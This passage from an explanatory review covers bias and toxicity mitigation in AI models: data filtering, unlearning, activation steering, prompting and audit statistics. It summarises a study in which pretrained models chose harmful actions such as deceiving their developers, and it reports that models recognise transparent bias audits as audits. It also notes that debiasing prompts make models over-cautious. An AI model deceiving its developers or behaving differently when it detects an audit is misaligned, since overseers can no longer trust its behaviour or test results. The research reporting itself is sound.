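| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Any word on the C4 list | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | not given |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but made the model worse at recognising toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. Longpre and colleagues therefore advise that pretraining should preserve a model's ability to recognise toxic text, and that developers should use later methods to limit what it writes. The word list reduced toxic output about as much as the 0.7 threshold did, but deleted 21% of the text instead of 14%.

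Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that part of the damage may come from having less text. Training a model on a random 61% of the corpus would help settle this. Trhlik and colleagues used a control like this in their BabyLM experiment, and removing harmless sentences did similar damage.

These results are weak evidence about social bias. One of the three measures of toxic output is called "representational bias", but it measures how often a model gives abusive continuations to prompts that mention a gender, race or religion, so a model that politely described every nurse as a woman would score zero. The strictest filter lowered this score from 3.9 to 1.2. The detection tests are slightly more relevant, because one of them covers offensive stereotypes. The strictest filter lowered the score on that test from 91.2 to 89.4, so filtering may make a model a little worse at spotting bias in other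 people's text.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and deliberately added toxic text. They trained one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, so adding toxic text didn't reduce the amount of clean data.

Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction among the model's activations. When a model has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, some of these directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap as

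entanglement of concept i = max over other concepts j of | vᵢ · vⱼ |

where each v is a direction with length 1. At 0, the concept overlaps with no other. Close to 1, it is hard to change one concept without changing another. In a very small model trained on artificial sequences, patterns that were rare in the data became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of them. Toxicity might behave similarly, so that a model trained on some toxic text would have a clearer internal representation of toxicity, and that would be easier to suppress.

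To suppress it, they mainly used activation steering, which shifts the model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful answers, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. In the table, toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and language loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better for both.

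| Later treatment | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Language loss, C4 only | Language loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

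Training on 4chan text made the model more toxic before treatment, but less toxic than the clean model after every treatment. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text better. The benefit of adding 4chan text shrank when it made up more than about 10% of the corpus.

This is good evidence that pretraining and later training should be planned together, at least for small models. Li and colleagues describe it as a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic data, but that is too strong a claim for models this small, trained on about 20 to 26 billion tokens. The approach also depends on the later treatment, because anyone who downloads the untreated model gets one that is more abusive than if its developers had left out the 4chan data.

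The experiment bears only indirectly on stereotypes. Many of the test prompts concern minorities, but Perspective API scored the answers for toxicity. Text from 4chan presumably contains many stereotypes, but the researchers didn't test whether steering a model away from abuse also weakens its associations between groups and traits.

### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

A developer can also leave harmful text in place and add text that contradicts it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with filtering on a different problem, whether text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between a safe action and a harmful one, such as deceiving the model's developers.

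The model trained on unfiltered text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding artificial documents about AI systems behaving well, equal to about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%.

The added documents described situations like those in the test, which could have made the test too easy. But on a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no documents, the figures were 40%, 22% and 6%. Much of the difference remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained models chose the harmful action 34% of the time if they had been trained without the added documents and 9% if they had been trained with them.

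Tice and colleagues did not study social bias, so their work supports adding counter-stereotypical text only by analogy. The analogy may be weak because far more of a corpus mentions men and women than mentions AI. Their word-based filter flagged about 9% of the corpus as related to AI, so adding text equal to 1% of the corpus is a sizeable change. Adding the same amount of text about female engineers and male nurses would change the overall pattern much less. Gender swapping, which also adds contrary examples, enlarged the BabyLM corpus by 59%.

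### The risk of filtering too little

Loose filtering also carries risks, especially for collections of images and captions. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared two open collections of image-caption pairs that the group LAION gathered from the web, one with 400 million pairs and the other with about 2 billion. A hate-speech detector marked 0.298% of sampled captions as hateful in the smaller collection and 0.344% in the larger one. One possible reason is that LAION loosened its filter for the larger collection, lowering the minimum score for how well an image and its caption match from 0.30 to 0.28.

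They then tested two CLIP-style models with the same design, one trained on each collection. The models had to match each of 597 standardised portraits with one of eight labels: "human being", four animal labels, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 14.0% with the smaller collection to 77.4% with the larger one. For Black women it rose from 21.2% to 41.3%.

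The increase in hateful captions is unlikely to explain such a jump on its own, since their share grew by only about 15%. The comparison uses only one pair of models, and the collections differed in size and content as well as filtering. The choice of labels also matters, because few people would caption a portrait "human being", and both models gave that label to fewer than one face in five across all groups.

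Later results have been mixed. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, repeated the comparison with 14 models. According to a summary in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), the larger collection increased the chance of the "criminal" label for Black and Latino men by 65% and 69% in some large models, but reduced it in some smaller ones. The summary also cites separate work in which the larger collection doubled a measure of gender skew. More data therefore doesn't reliably dilute bias, though it doesn't always increase it.

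Stricter curation doesn't remove every problem either. *DataComp* (2023) describes models trained on filtered web images in which the researchers had blurred people's faces. These models labelled at most 0.1% of the faces in any group as non-human, but they misclassified 20.7% of Black men, 19.3% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men as women. The 0.1% isn't directly comparable with the LAION results, because this test also offered labels that named a race and gender, which gave the models a more natural choice than "human being".

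### Designing a better filter

The most useful safeguard is to measure how often a filter wrongly deletes text about or by each group. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing flag rates by group alongside every word list. Those rates should cover all mentions of a group, since the flagged ones alone can mislead. They should also separate harmful text from harmless text, because a group that attracts more abuse will lose more text even to a perfect filter. If people label a random sample, a developer can calculate

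wrongful-removal ratio = share of harmless text about the group that the filter deletes / share of other harmless text that it deletes

If a filter deletes 8% of harmless sentences about transgender people and 2% of other harmless sentences, the ratio of the two rates is 4. Comparing only harmless sentences follows the idea behind equalized odds, which compares groups only among cases that deserve the same decision. The people who label the sample should include members of the groups concerned. They may still disagree, as the three native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study did about stereotypes, so a developer should publish the disagreement along with the average.

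A filter should also take context into account, as Udagawa and colleagues' method does by classifying a sentence's tone. But context-aware filters need the same checks, since most of the 16 model-based filters favoured White Mainstream English. Filtering sentence by sentence can at least remove an insult without discarding the rest of the page.

Li and colleagues also tested two methods that label toxic text instead of deleting it, so that a prompt can later ask for non-toxic text. These methods scored 22.0 and 19.0 for toxicity on the test in the table above, compared with 41.4 for the untreated clean model. Labelling keeps the text available for learning to recognise abuse, but it relies on the same imperfect classifiers. Labelling a harmless sentence about a minority as toxic would teach the model that the topic itself is toxic.

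Developers should also keep a record of what they delete. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of the C4 word list only because they could compare the corpus with a version made without it. They recommend that corpus makers analyse the text they exclude as well as the text they include.

If a group's text is scarce before filtering starts, a fairer filter can't supply more of it. Eleven of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested preferred transcripts of everyday African American speech to song lyrics and tweets. Few such transcripts exist online, so developers would have to work with speakers to collect more.

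## How does data curation compare with other ways of reducing bias?

Curating data changes what a model learns from. Developers can also train a finished model further, edit its activations as it runs, change its instructions, or change how they turn its scores into decisions. These methods cost far less than a new round of pretraining, and people who have never seen the training data can use some of them.

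### Preference training

Preference training teaches a model to favour some answers over others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains on the pairs themselves, using the loss

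loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(better) / p₀(better) ) − log( p(worse) / p₀(worse) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer, p₀ is that probability before training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that continue the same sentence. For a sentence about a physicist getting ready for work, the better continuation describes a young woman with perfect vision, and the worse one describes an older white man with glasses.

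Researchers can compare a model before and after this kind of training to find out whether the training removes bias or hides it. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B, which share the same pretraining. Its explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for instance, "black" goes with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet". Its implicit prompts asked the model to pair the words itself. An unbiased model would agree with the explicit statements 0% of the time and, by pairing the words at random, produce the stereotypical pairing 50% of the time.

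Post-training cut explicit agreement from 49.6% to 8.1%, but stereotyped pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Sun and colleagues argue that the post-trained model processes "black" and "white" as colours in the implicit prompts, so its training against racism does not take effect. They tested this on the smaller Llama 3 8B by replacing its activations for the two words with those from a phrase plainly about race. Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

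But if the model treats the words as colours, much of the 91.4% may not be racial bias. Revolvers are often black, and English uses "black" for many bad things. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model made stereotyped pairings 38.5% of the time, below the neutral 50%. The experiment shows that explicit questions can miss an association that post-training has strengthened, but it's weak evidence of hidden racism.

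Smaller models showed a milder version of this pattern. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) followed two Llama 3.2 models through alignment training. Explicit bias fell steadily, almost to zero in the three-billion-parameter model, while implicit bias barely changed. *Aligning to What?* (2025) trained its own models with RLHF and similar methods, and also judged them inadequate for reducing bias.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Redirected, Not Removed* that safety training teaches models to refuse questions that look like bias tests, while the stereotypes remain everywhere else. The researchers, who work for the AI safety vendor Enkrypt AI, gave about 45,000 prompts to seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their figures fit the claim poorly. When the prompt openly asked for a choice between two groups, the models refused only 16.1% of the time on average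 and gave the stereotyped answer in 98% of the remaining cases. On sentence completion, a less obvious test, the share of stereotyped answers was lower, at 81.5%. The study also did not test versions of the same models from before safety training.

The paper has better evidence for a narrower claim, that training a model not to insult people can leave flattering stereotypes about privileged groups almost unchanged. The models refused to link a racial group with a bad trait 13.6% of the time, but with a good trait only 3.4% of the time. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%.

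Studies of models' internals also found little change. Yahia and colleagues found that post-training largely preserves the bias from pretraining, and *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the neurons involved in bias hardly shifted between layers over eight post-training checkpoints of Olmo 3. Current preference training seems mainly to change how a model answers questions plainly about a group, which is still useful because users do ask them.

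### Unlearning

Unlearning makes a particular answer less likely by reversing the ordinary training procedure, which adjusts a model's weights to make the text in its data more likely. This works better for poison recipes, which the model should never produce, than for stereotypes. If the model can never answer "women" when asked who has difficulty repaying loans, it will always answer "men".

Arzaghi and colleagues designed fairness-aware concept unlearning (FACU) to avoid this problem. They compare the probabilities of the stereotyped answer and its alternative, after dividing each by their sum:

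gap = | p̂(stereotyped answer) − p̂(alternative) |

If a model gives "women" a probability of 39% and "men" 11%, with the rest going to other words, the shares are 0.78 and 0.22, and the gap is 0.56. The method trains the model to minimise

total loss = −λ₁ × unlearning + λ₂ × learning + λ₃ × gap penalty + λ₄ × drift penalty

The unlearning term lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer, and the learning term raises the probability of the alternative. The gap penalty is the average squared difference between the two probabilities, so it grows if either answer becomes much more likely than the other. The drift penalty keeps the model's answers to neutral questions close to what they were. The λs set each term's weight.

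Arzaghi and colleagues tested FACU on three instruction-tuned models and compared it with three other remedies. One of these was self-debiasing, in which extra prompts steer the model away from stereotypes. The table shows the average gap on questions about gender and money:

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 0.614 | 0.418 |
| Self-debiasing | 0.414 | 0.412 | 0.366 |
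| DPO | 0.510 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Plain unlearning | 0.390 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| FACU | 0.059 | 0.092 | 0.029 |

Plain unlearning reversed the bias in the two smaller models, which came to favour the anti-stereotyped answer almost completely. FACU cut the gap by 85% to 93% and hardly affected how well the models predicted ordinary text. It also reduced gender bias on BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, although the researchers hadn't trained the models on either.

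They then tested whether the smaller gap led to fairer decisions. They used three datasets about people's employment, income and credit risk, and wrote out each person's record as text. In one set-up, the language model turned the text into numbers for a simple statistical classifier. In the other, they fine-tuned the language model to make the prediction.

In the fine-tuned models, FACU improved 23 of 27 fairness scores, so its effect largely survived further training. But most of the improvements were small. On the income data, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions shrank by only 2% to 3%, for example from 0.313 to 0.303 in Gemma. More men than women in those records have high incomes, so an accurate classifier will reproduce much of the gap even if it relies very little on stereotypes.

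Arzaghi and colleagues also combined FACU with counterfactual data augmentation, which here meant training the classifier on extra copies of the records with the person's gender changed. When the language models only supplied numbers for a simple classifier, this worked very well on the employment data:

| Gap in favourable predictions | Llama | Gemma | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.084 | 0.071 | 0.075 |
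| Augmentation | 0.080 | 0.061 | 0.073 |
| FACU | 0.071 | 0.054 | 0.063 |
| Both | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.016 |

Accuracy also rose slightly. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same data, the combination did no better than FACU alone. On the credit data, augmentation lowered the simple classifiers' accuracy by 7 to 10 points, with or without FACU.

The researchers report stronger statistical significance for FACU combined with augmentation than for FACU alone, but the p-values don't seem comparable. Recalculating from the published scores gives FACU's p-values if only the nine fine-tuned cases are counted, and the combination's if all 18 cases across both set-ups are counted. Over all 18, FACU alone narrowed the gap in favourable predictions 16 times and the combination 15 times. Adding augmentation didn't make an improvement more likely, though it can make one much larger.

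Adding self-debiasing to FACU did not significantly improve results overall. It nearly closed Llama's gap on the employment data, leaving it at 0.007, but on the credit data it left Gemma's accuracy at 47.5% and Phi's at 51.7%, both close to chance. These tests cover only gender, treated as two groups, and models with at most eight billion parameters.

### Steering internal activations

Steering leaves a model's weights alone and edits its activations while it runs. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used it to stop models from taking race and gender into account when they screen job applicants. For race, the procedure is:

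1. Run the model on texts about White people and texts about Black people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result to get a direction u of length 1, along which the two groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. When the model reads an application, move each activation v to that midpoint:

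v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

If the averages along u are 3 for White applicants and 1 for Black applicants, the method sets every applicant's activation along u to the midpoint, 2. The rest of the activation stays the same, so the model can still use the applicant's qualifications. The method makes this change in every layer and for every token.

Karvonen and Marks compared steering with prompting in a hiring test. The models read real information technology CVs and decided whether to invite each applicant to an interview. The CVs differed only in names that suggested the applicant's race or gender. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. In this simple version, interview rates were nearly equal across groups.

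The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the details were Meta's, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points, despite the same warnings. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Asking the three commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

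The models consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was the cause, but removing it made little difference. The bias was not visible in the models' written reasoning either. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and it never mentioned either as a reason.

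Steering kept the gaps below 2.5 points in all conditions tested, and usually below 1 point. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as Morehouse (historically Black) or Emory (mostly White), even though the researchers had derived the steering direction from unrelated artificial texts. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 and 0.5 points in two of the four steered models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the others.

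This is the most realistic evidence for any of the later remedies, but the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, and the test covered only two races and two genders. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers could use it on the four open models but not on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. They cite an earlier attempt to edit out race that roughly halved the bias in two small models but worked poorly when the prompt's format changed.

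Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making race more prominent in a model's activations, whereas Karvonen and Marks reduced it by neutralising race in the activations. The two approaches suit different tasks. When pairing words, a model has to detect that race is involved before it can avoid the stereotype, but when it screens CVs, race should not affect its output.

### Prompting and self-correction

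Anyone who uses a model can change the prompt. Xu and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt with four kinds of training. The prompts worked as follows:

- Self-awareness warns the model about a type of bias.
- Self-reflection asks the model to check its first answer for bias and answer again.
- Self-help has the model rewrite the question to remove bias, then answer the new version in a fresh session.
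- Chain of thought asks the model to reason step by step about avoiding bias.

The training methods were DPO, supervised fine-tuning on anti-stereotyped answers, a form of RLHF that scores helpfulness and harm separately, and a task vector. For the task vector, the researchers trained a copy of the model to give biased answers, calculated how its weights changed, and subtracted that change from the original model's weights.

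They scored every method on ambiguous questions from BBQ and on FairMT-Bench, a set of five-turn conversations, using

bias-free score = answers that don't follow the stereotype / all answers

Seven models took part, and four of them received all eight treatments. These are the average scores for those four (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek, each with seven or eight billion parameters):

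| Method | BBQ | FairMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 68.9% |
| Self-awareness | 66.1% | 91.4% |
| Self-reflection | 75.5% | 86.5% |
| Self-help | 88.4% | 76.3% |
| Chain of thought | 81.2% | 95.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.0% | 73.8% |
| DPO | 62.2% | 73.9% |
| Task vector | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| RLHF with a harm score | 44.2% | 59.5% |

Prompting generally did better than training, and its advantage grew with model size across five sizes of Qwen 2.5. The task vector was the only training method that rivalled the prompts on BBQ, but it also lowered accuracy on a reading test by 11 to 23 points. The RLHF method made most of the models worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that its reward for helpfulness made the models more decisive, so they answered "unknown" less often.

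The comparison favours prompting in two ways. The training methods that target stereotypes used data from StereoSet, in which the better answer goes against the stereotype, whereas the right answer to an ambiguous BBQ question is "unknown". A prompt that warns of bias gives the model a direct hint to answer "unknown". The score also counts an anti-stereotyped guess as bias-free, so a model that picked one of the two people at random would score 50%.

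Since the test has no questions with a clear answer, it can't show whether a model has become too cautious. Chen, Luo and colleagues included questions with clear answers in *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026). A simple instruction to avoid bias lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on these questions from 87% to 77%. Asking the model to reconsider its answer raised its accuracy on ambiguous questions to 99%, but its accuracy on the clear ones was 79%.

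Their own method largely avoids this loss. For a question about a grandfather and his grandson, the model answers once as an older person, once as a younger one and once as a neutral member of the public. Each persona reads the others' answers and revises its own over several rounds. The model then drops the personas and gives a final answer. Llama 70B reached 99% on ambiguous questions and 87% on clear ones, but each question required at least ten calls to the model.

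### Why studies of prompting disagree

A study from Apple appears to contradict *BiasFreeBench*. Sivakumar and colleagues, who found the close correlation between intrinsic bias and bias after prompting, also found that no prompting strategy worked consistently. In each sentence of their pronoun test, the model chooses between two occupations. For each of 40 occupations, they calculate

bias = rate of choosing the occupation when the pronoun is male − rate when it is female

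The overall score is the average of these numbers, ignoring their signs. They also correlate the 40 numbers from before prompting with the 40 from after.

Both studies can be right, because a correlation measures the pattern of bias, not its size. Suppose a model's bias is 40 points for carpenters, 20 for drivers and −30 for nurses. If a prompt halves all three, their correlation with the original numbers is 1. Llama 3 70B showed a similar result. Its overall bias score was 22.0% when the researchers measured it intrinsically and 9.9% when they posed the task as a question, but the correlation was still at least 0.94.

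Some prompts also reduced the size of the bias in the Apple study. These are results for Llama 3 8B:

| Prompt | Overall bias | Correlation with intrinsic bias |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Self-debiasing by asking again | 29.6% | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| "Most" people in each job have the less typical gender | 9.3% | −0.47 |

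The placeholder method replaces the loaded words with neutral ones, lets the model reason about the facts, and then puts the original words back. It greatly reduced bias in this model, but in Mistral, Falcon and the larger Llama the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95. The last prompt in the table works by stating the opposite stereotype, for example that most flutists are men. That claim would mislead a model in any task where the true proportions matter.

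Sivakumar and colleagues also tried curating data on a small scale, inside the prompt. They gave Llama 3 8B 100 worked examples that went against stereotypes, with more examples for the occupations in which it was most biased. The overall score fell to 15.1%, with a correlation of 0.91.

The difference between correlation and size doesn't explain everything. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reconsider raised its bias-free score from 52% to 83% in *BiasFreeBench*, while a similar prompt slightly increased bias in Llama 3 8B in the Apple study. The different tasks may explain these results. A BBQ question about whether a jogger or a wheelchair user is productive looks like a bias test, but a question about a pronoun looks like a grammar question, so a model may find nothing to correct.

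Bias in decisions is harder to fix with a prompt than bias in quiz answers. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to approve or reject requests such as loans and visas, in English and Dutch. Their best instruction reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by an average of 27%. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and Gemini write programs that make decisions about people, and found that bias remained common after four prompt-based remedies. A biased program is a particular concern because it can keep making decisions long after the conversation that produced it.

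### Adjusting outputs and decision thresholds

A lender or employer can also set a different cut-off score for each group. Suppose a bank approves everyone who scores at least 600, and this includes 80% of the people in group A who would repay, but only 60% of those in group B. The bank could lower the cut-off for group B until it approves 80% of the people who would repay in that group too.

The lower cut-off also lets in more people from group B who will default. Equalized odds requires equal approval rates among defaulters as well as among those who repay, and one cut-off per group usually can't satisfy both conditions. Hardt and colleagues' solution can involve chance. For example, the bank might approve everyone above 620, no one below 560, and a fixed share, chosen at random, of those in between. In effect, the bank gives up some accuracy in the group where its scores predict repayment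 better, until the error rates in the two groups match.

Setting different cut-offs for different groups acts directly on the gap that an auditor would measure. On the income data, FACU still left Gemma with an equalized-odds gap of 0.280, which suitable cut-offs could close completely on existing records. Setting cut-offs requires no access to the model's weights or training data. But the decision-maker must know each person's group, have trustworthy records of outcomes, and recalculate the cut-offs when the model or the applicants change. The method can also be illegal. For example, the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

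Cut-offs don't help with a chatbot's prose. The equivalent for prose is a program that rewrites or blocks biased answers, but such guardrails can flag harmless mentions of minorities too often.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to use the same large model to compare curated pretraining data with remedies applied after pretraining. Trhlik and colleagues come closest, using a small model called a BabyLM. They changed its training data and, separately, tried six later remedies on a version trained on the original data. Two of these remedies subtract gender or race from the model's internal representations, and the other four continue its training in different ways. A training loss that penalises stereotyped pronoun choices reduced bias most but also harmed language skill most. Subtracting race did not reduce overall bias and made the model less accurate. The researchers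 describe changing the data before pretraining as the most stable remedy, but they base this on earlier work and don't rank their own results.

Comparing percentages across studies doesn't show which method reduces bias more. Balanced data left 72% to 88% of the largest occupational gender gap in SigLIP, while FACU left 7% to 15% of the probability gap in language models. The SigLIP figures come from matching pictures with jobs, and the FACU figures come from questions much like the ones used in training.

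Indirect comparisons support two weaker conclusions. First, neither changing the task data nor changing the model was clearly better everywhere when Arzaghi and colleagues tested both on the same decisions. On the income data, augmentation, which changes the task data, reduced Phi's equalized-odds gap from 0.399 to 0.305, while FACU, which changes the model, reduced it to 0.362. In Gemma, augmentation had no effect, while FACU reduced the gap from 0.315 to 0.280. Second, work on other problems, such as toxic language, suggests that the effect of a later remedy depends on the pretraining data. Li and colleagues could steer a model away from toxicity more easily when its pretraining data included some toxic text.

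| Remedy | What it changes | Who can apply it | Cost | Does it last? | Side effects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curating pretraining data | What the model first learns | The developer | Very high, because it means repeating pretraining | Doesn't depend on one prompt; later data can undo some effects | Can remove text by or about minorities | Controlled experiments, mostly on small models |
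| Curating task data | Examples for one task | Anyone who fine-tunes the model | Low to moderate, for each task | Until the next fine-tuning | Overcorrection; sometimes lower accuracy | Mixed |
| Preference training | Which answers the model favours | Anyone with the weights | Moderate | Weaker when a question isn't plainly about a group | Uneven refusals | A few before-and-after comparisons |
| Unlearning with a gap penalty | Probabilities of paired answers | Anyone with the weights | One short training run | Mostly survived fine-tuning | Plain unlearning can reverse the bias | One study, on gender |
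| Steering | Activations during use | Anyone who runs the model themselves | Low | Held up under new prompts; untested after fine-tuning | Slight loss of general knowledge | One realistic hiring study |
| Prompting | Instructions | Any user | From almost nothing to ten or more calls per question | New context can undo it | Too many "unknown" answers | Many studies, with conflicting results |
| Adjusting cut-offs | Final decisions | Whoever makes the decision | Very low, given group data | Needs recalculating when scores change | Lower accuracy; legal limits | Mathematical proof, but no direct comparison with the other remedies |

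### Where to intervene first

The main argument for starting with the data is that every user of a model inherits what the model learned in pretraining. A company that downloads an open model may never test it for bias, let alone steer it. Ordinary training after pretraining doesn't solve the problem. In the Apple study, instruction fine-tuning was associated with a drop in bias from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral 7B and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon 40B, and the pattern across occupations stayed almost the same. A model with weaker stereotypes would also depend less on an anti-bias prompt that stops working when somebody adds a company's name.

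Supporters of remedies applied after pretraining can reply that the right proportions depend on the purpose, so a general model has no single correct target. A developer must choose one mixture of data before pretraining, whereas a user can choose a target for each purpose. Later remedies are also inexpensive enough to test on the actual task and abandon if they fail. Steering removed most of the gap in a fairly realistic hiring test, and no experiment with pretraining data has shown anything comparable.

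For a tool that makes decisions about people, this second argument seems stronger at present, because whoever runs the tool can measure its decisions and correct them directly, without waiting for a developer to train a new model. The argument for data curation is stronger for a general chatbot, because its developer can't foresee every question and most of its users will never correct for bias themselves.

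Developers can also combine data curation with later remedies. Curating pretraining data could weaken the associations that cause problems in many uses, and later remedies could address what remains in each use. The employment results for FACU and augmentation show that combining remedies can have a large benefit, but the credit results with self-debiasing show that it can also ruin a model's accuracy. Developers therefore need to test each combination on the task itself and report accuracy alongside bias.

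## How is a model audited for bias, and what can an audit miss?

A bias audit is a systematic check of how a system treats different groups, measured against a stated standard. The methods are much the same whether the auditor works for the developer or is independent of it. The auditor decides which groups to compare, which result counts as favourable and how large a gap is acceptable, then collects the system's decisions about real people or sends it invented cases.

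### Impact ratios

With real decisions, the usual measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a hiring tool sends 30% of men and 20% of women to an interview. The impact ratio for women is 20/30 = 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, because the applicants may differ in relevant qualifications.

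Chance can also produce a low ratio. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore follow US guidance in also requiring the gap to be statistically significant. They calculate

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. They count a gap as significant if z is at least 1.96. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap that large in either direction would occur about 5% of the time.

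With 100 men and 100 women, the hiring tool's z is 1.6, so it would pass the significance test despite its ratio of 0.67. With 150 of each and the same selection rates, z is 2.0 and the tool would fail.

The ratio also depends on how selective the tool is. Selection rates of 3% and 2% give a ratio of 0.67, although the gap is only one percentage point. Rates of 90% and 75% give 0.83, which passes, even though the tool rejects members of the second group two and a half times as often. An auditor should therefore publish the rates as well as the ratio.

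### Paired tests

A paired test shows whether the tool reacts to the group itself. The auditor submits each application twice, changing only a detail that signals the group, such as the name. Suppose an auditor does this with 1,000 CVs, using names common among White Americans in one version and among Black Americans in the other:

| | Black name invited | Black name rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White name invited | 220 | 50 |
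| White name rejected | 30 | 700 |

The tool invites 27% of applicants with White names and 25% of those with Black names. Only the 80 pairs with different results are informative, and if the name made no difference, they should split about evenly. The standard test compares the two numbers:

z = (50 − 30) / √(50 + 30) = 2.2

This result is statistically significant, so the names probably affected the decisions. If the auditor had sent 1,000 CVs with White names and a different 1,000 with Black names, the same rates would have given a z of only 1.0, because differences between the CVs would have added noise.

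The impact ratio in this example is 0.93, so a tool can pass the four-fifths rule and still react to race. Conversely, a tool that ignores names but penalizes employment gaps would pass the paired test, yet it might select far fewer women. The two methods measure different things, so a thorough audit of a hiring tool needs both.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied paired tests to language models, using 24,024 pairs per model to test 14 models for racial bias and 48,048 pairs per model to test 13 models for gender bias. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while the models released since 2024 either favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, or showed no gap. An auditor who looked only for discrimination against women would have missed the bias in the newer models.

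The order in which an auditor lists applicants can affect a model's choices as much as the applicants' names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. But the models favoured the first candidate on a list, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect the researchers measured. An auditor who always listed the White applicant first could mistake this order effect for racial bias.

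When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models two candidates who were identical except for one detail, the models declared a tie every time, whether that detail was race or a hobby. The models also nearly always recognised a transparent audit as an audit. This makes a clean result less reassuring, although it doesn't prove that the models would behave differently if they didn't recognise the audit. Karvonen and Marks's hiring test gives another reason for caution about clean results, since adding ordinary details about an employer produced racial gaps that the simpler version had not shown.

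### An audit of accents

Auditors can also vary a voice instead of a name. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compares how speech models, which take spoken questions directly, respond to six accents. The audit covered 2,880 interactions, and a language model judged the replies.

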